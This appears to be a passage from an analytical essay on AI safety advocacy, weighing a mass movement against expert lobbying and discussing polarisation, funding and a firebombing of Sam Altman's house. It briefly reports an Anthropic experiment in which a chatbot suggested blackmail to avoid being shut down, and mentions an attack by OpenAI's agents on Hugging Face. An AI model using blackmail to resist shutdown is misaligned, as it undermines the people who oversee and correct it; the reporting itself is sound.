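A warning can be true even if it is self-interested, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about fires. Self-interest is still a good reason to give the company's word little weight and look for other evidence, such as what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, experiments that outsiders can repeat, and the opinions of scientists with no financial stake. Those opinions vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, reported that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, though this was before the Hugging Face attack. Reassurances deserve the same suspicion, because a company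 also profits when people believe its product is safe.

People outside the companies also gain from fear. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

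### Should the field build a mass movement?

Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change, you might think something had gone wrong. The climate movement could draw large crowds to protests, which the AI safety field can't do. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

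Transformer argues that the field should get its power from voters, workers and customers instead of private meetings with executives and officials. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks the field will never match the industry's money and influence without allies who have power of their own. He would organise protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, concerns he thinks all result from a few unaccountable companies gathering enormous power. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues supports his choice of subjects. This approach should also make the field less dependent on the industry, because a politician who fears losing an election will listen to voters whether or not an AI company introduces them.

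Much of the effort to warn the public has so far gone into paying people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has its own YouTube channel, but all the videos on it in 2025 and 2026 together got just over 8,000 views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's popular science show, which got 1.8 million views. But a sponsored presenter does not necessarily believe the warning. Green said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

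Anton Leicht opposes a mass movement and would rather have several organisations with different politics. He fears that a movement about everything people dislike in AI will end up dropping existential risk. Its members might, for example, win a ban on new data centres and stop campaigning before anyone had required companies to test their models. He also thinks a badly run movement could ruin the field's best assets, which are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. Spartz's change of title shows how easily this could happen. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whoever has organised.

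McCoy and Leicht can each cite the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. A broad alliance stopped Congress from blocking those laws in 2025, as McCoy would expect. A year later, ARI attacked a draft law with serious safety provisions, partly to keep that alliance together, which is the kind of compromise Leicht worries about.

A popular movement could also make AI safety a cause of the left. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from September 18 to 21, found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had already polarised the field. Some organisers are trying to avoid this. The Future of Life Institute helped promote a declaration on AI that Bernie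 Sanders and Steve Bannon endorsed, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank.

The most serious risk is violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that wants AI development halted. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

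Transformer argues that political organising would make such attacks less likely by giving angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives. This is plausible, but someone who expects everyone to die within a few years may feel more desperate than someone worried about the climate in 2080. Organisers would at least need to offer people achievable goals, such as a state law or a local vote, and expel anyone who talked about burning things down.

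A mass movement might not end the field's dependence on technology money. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. A video campaign can have the same problem if its donors made their fortunes in AI. The Future of Life Institute, an early recipient of Elon Musk's money, plans to spend $100,000 a month on creators. About 60,000 people would each have to give $20 a year to replace that money.
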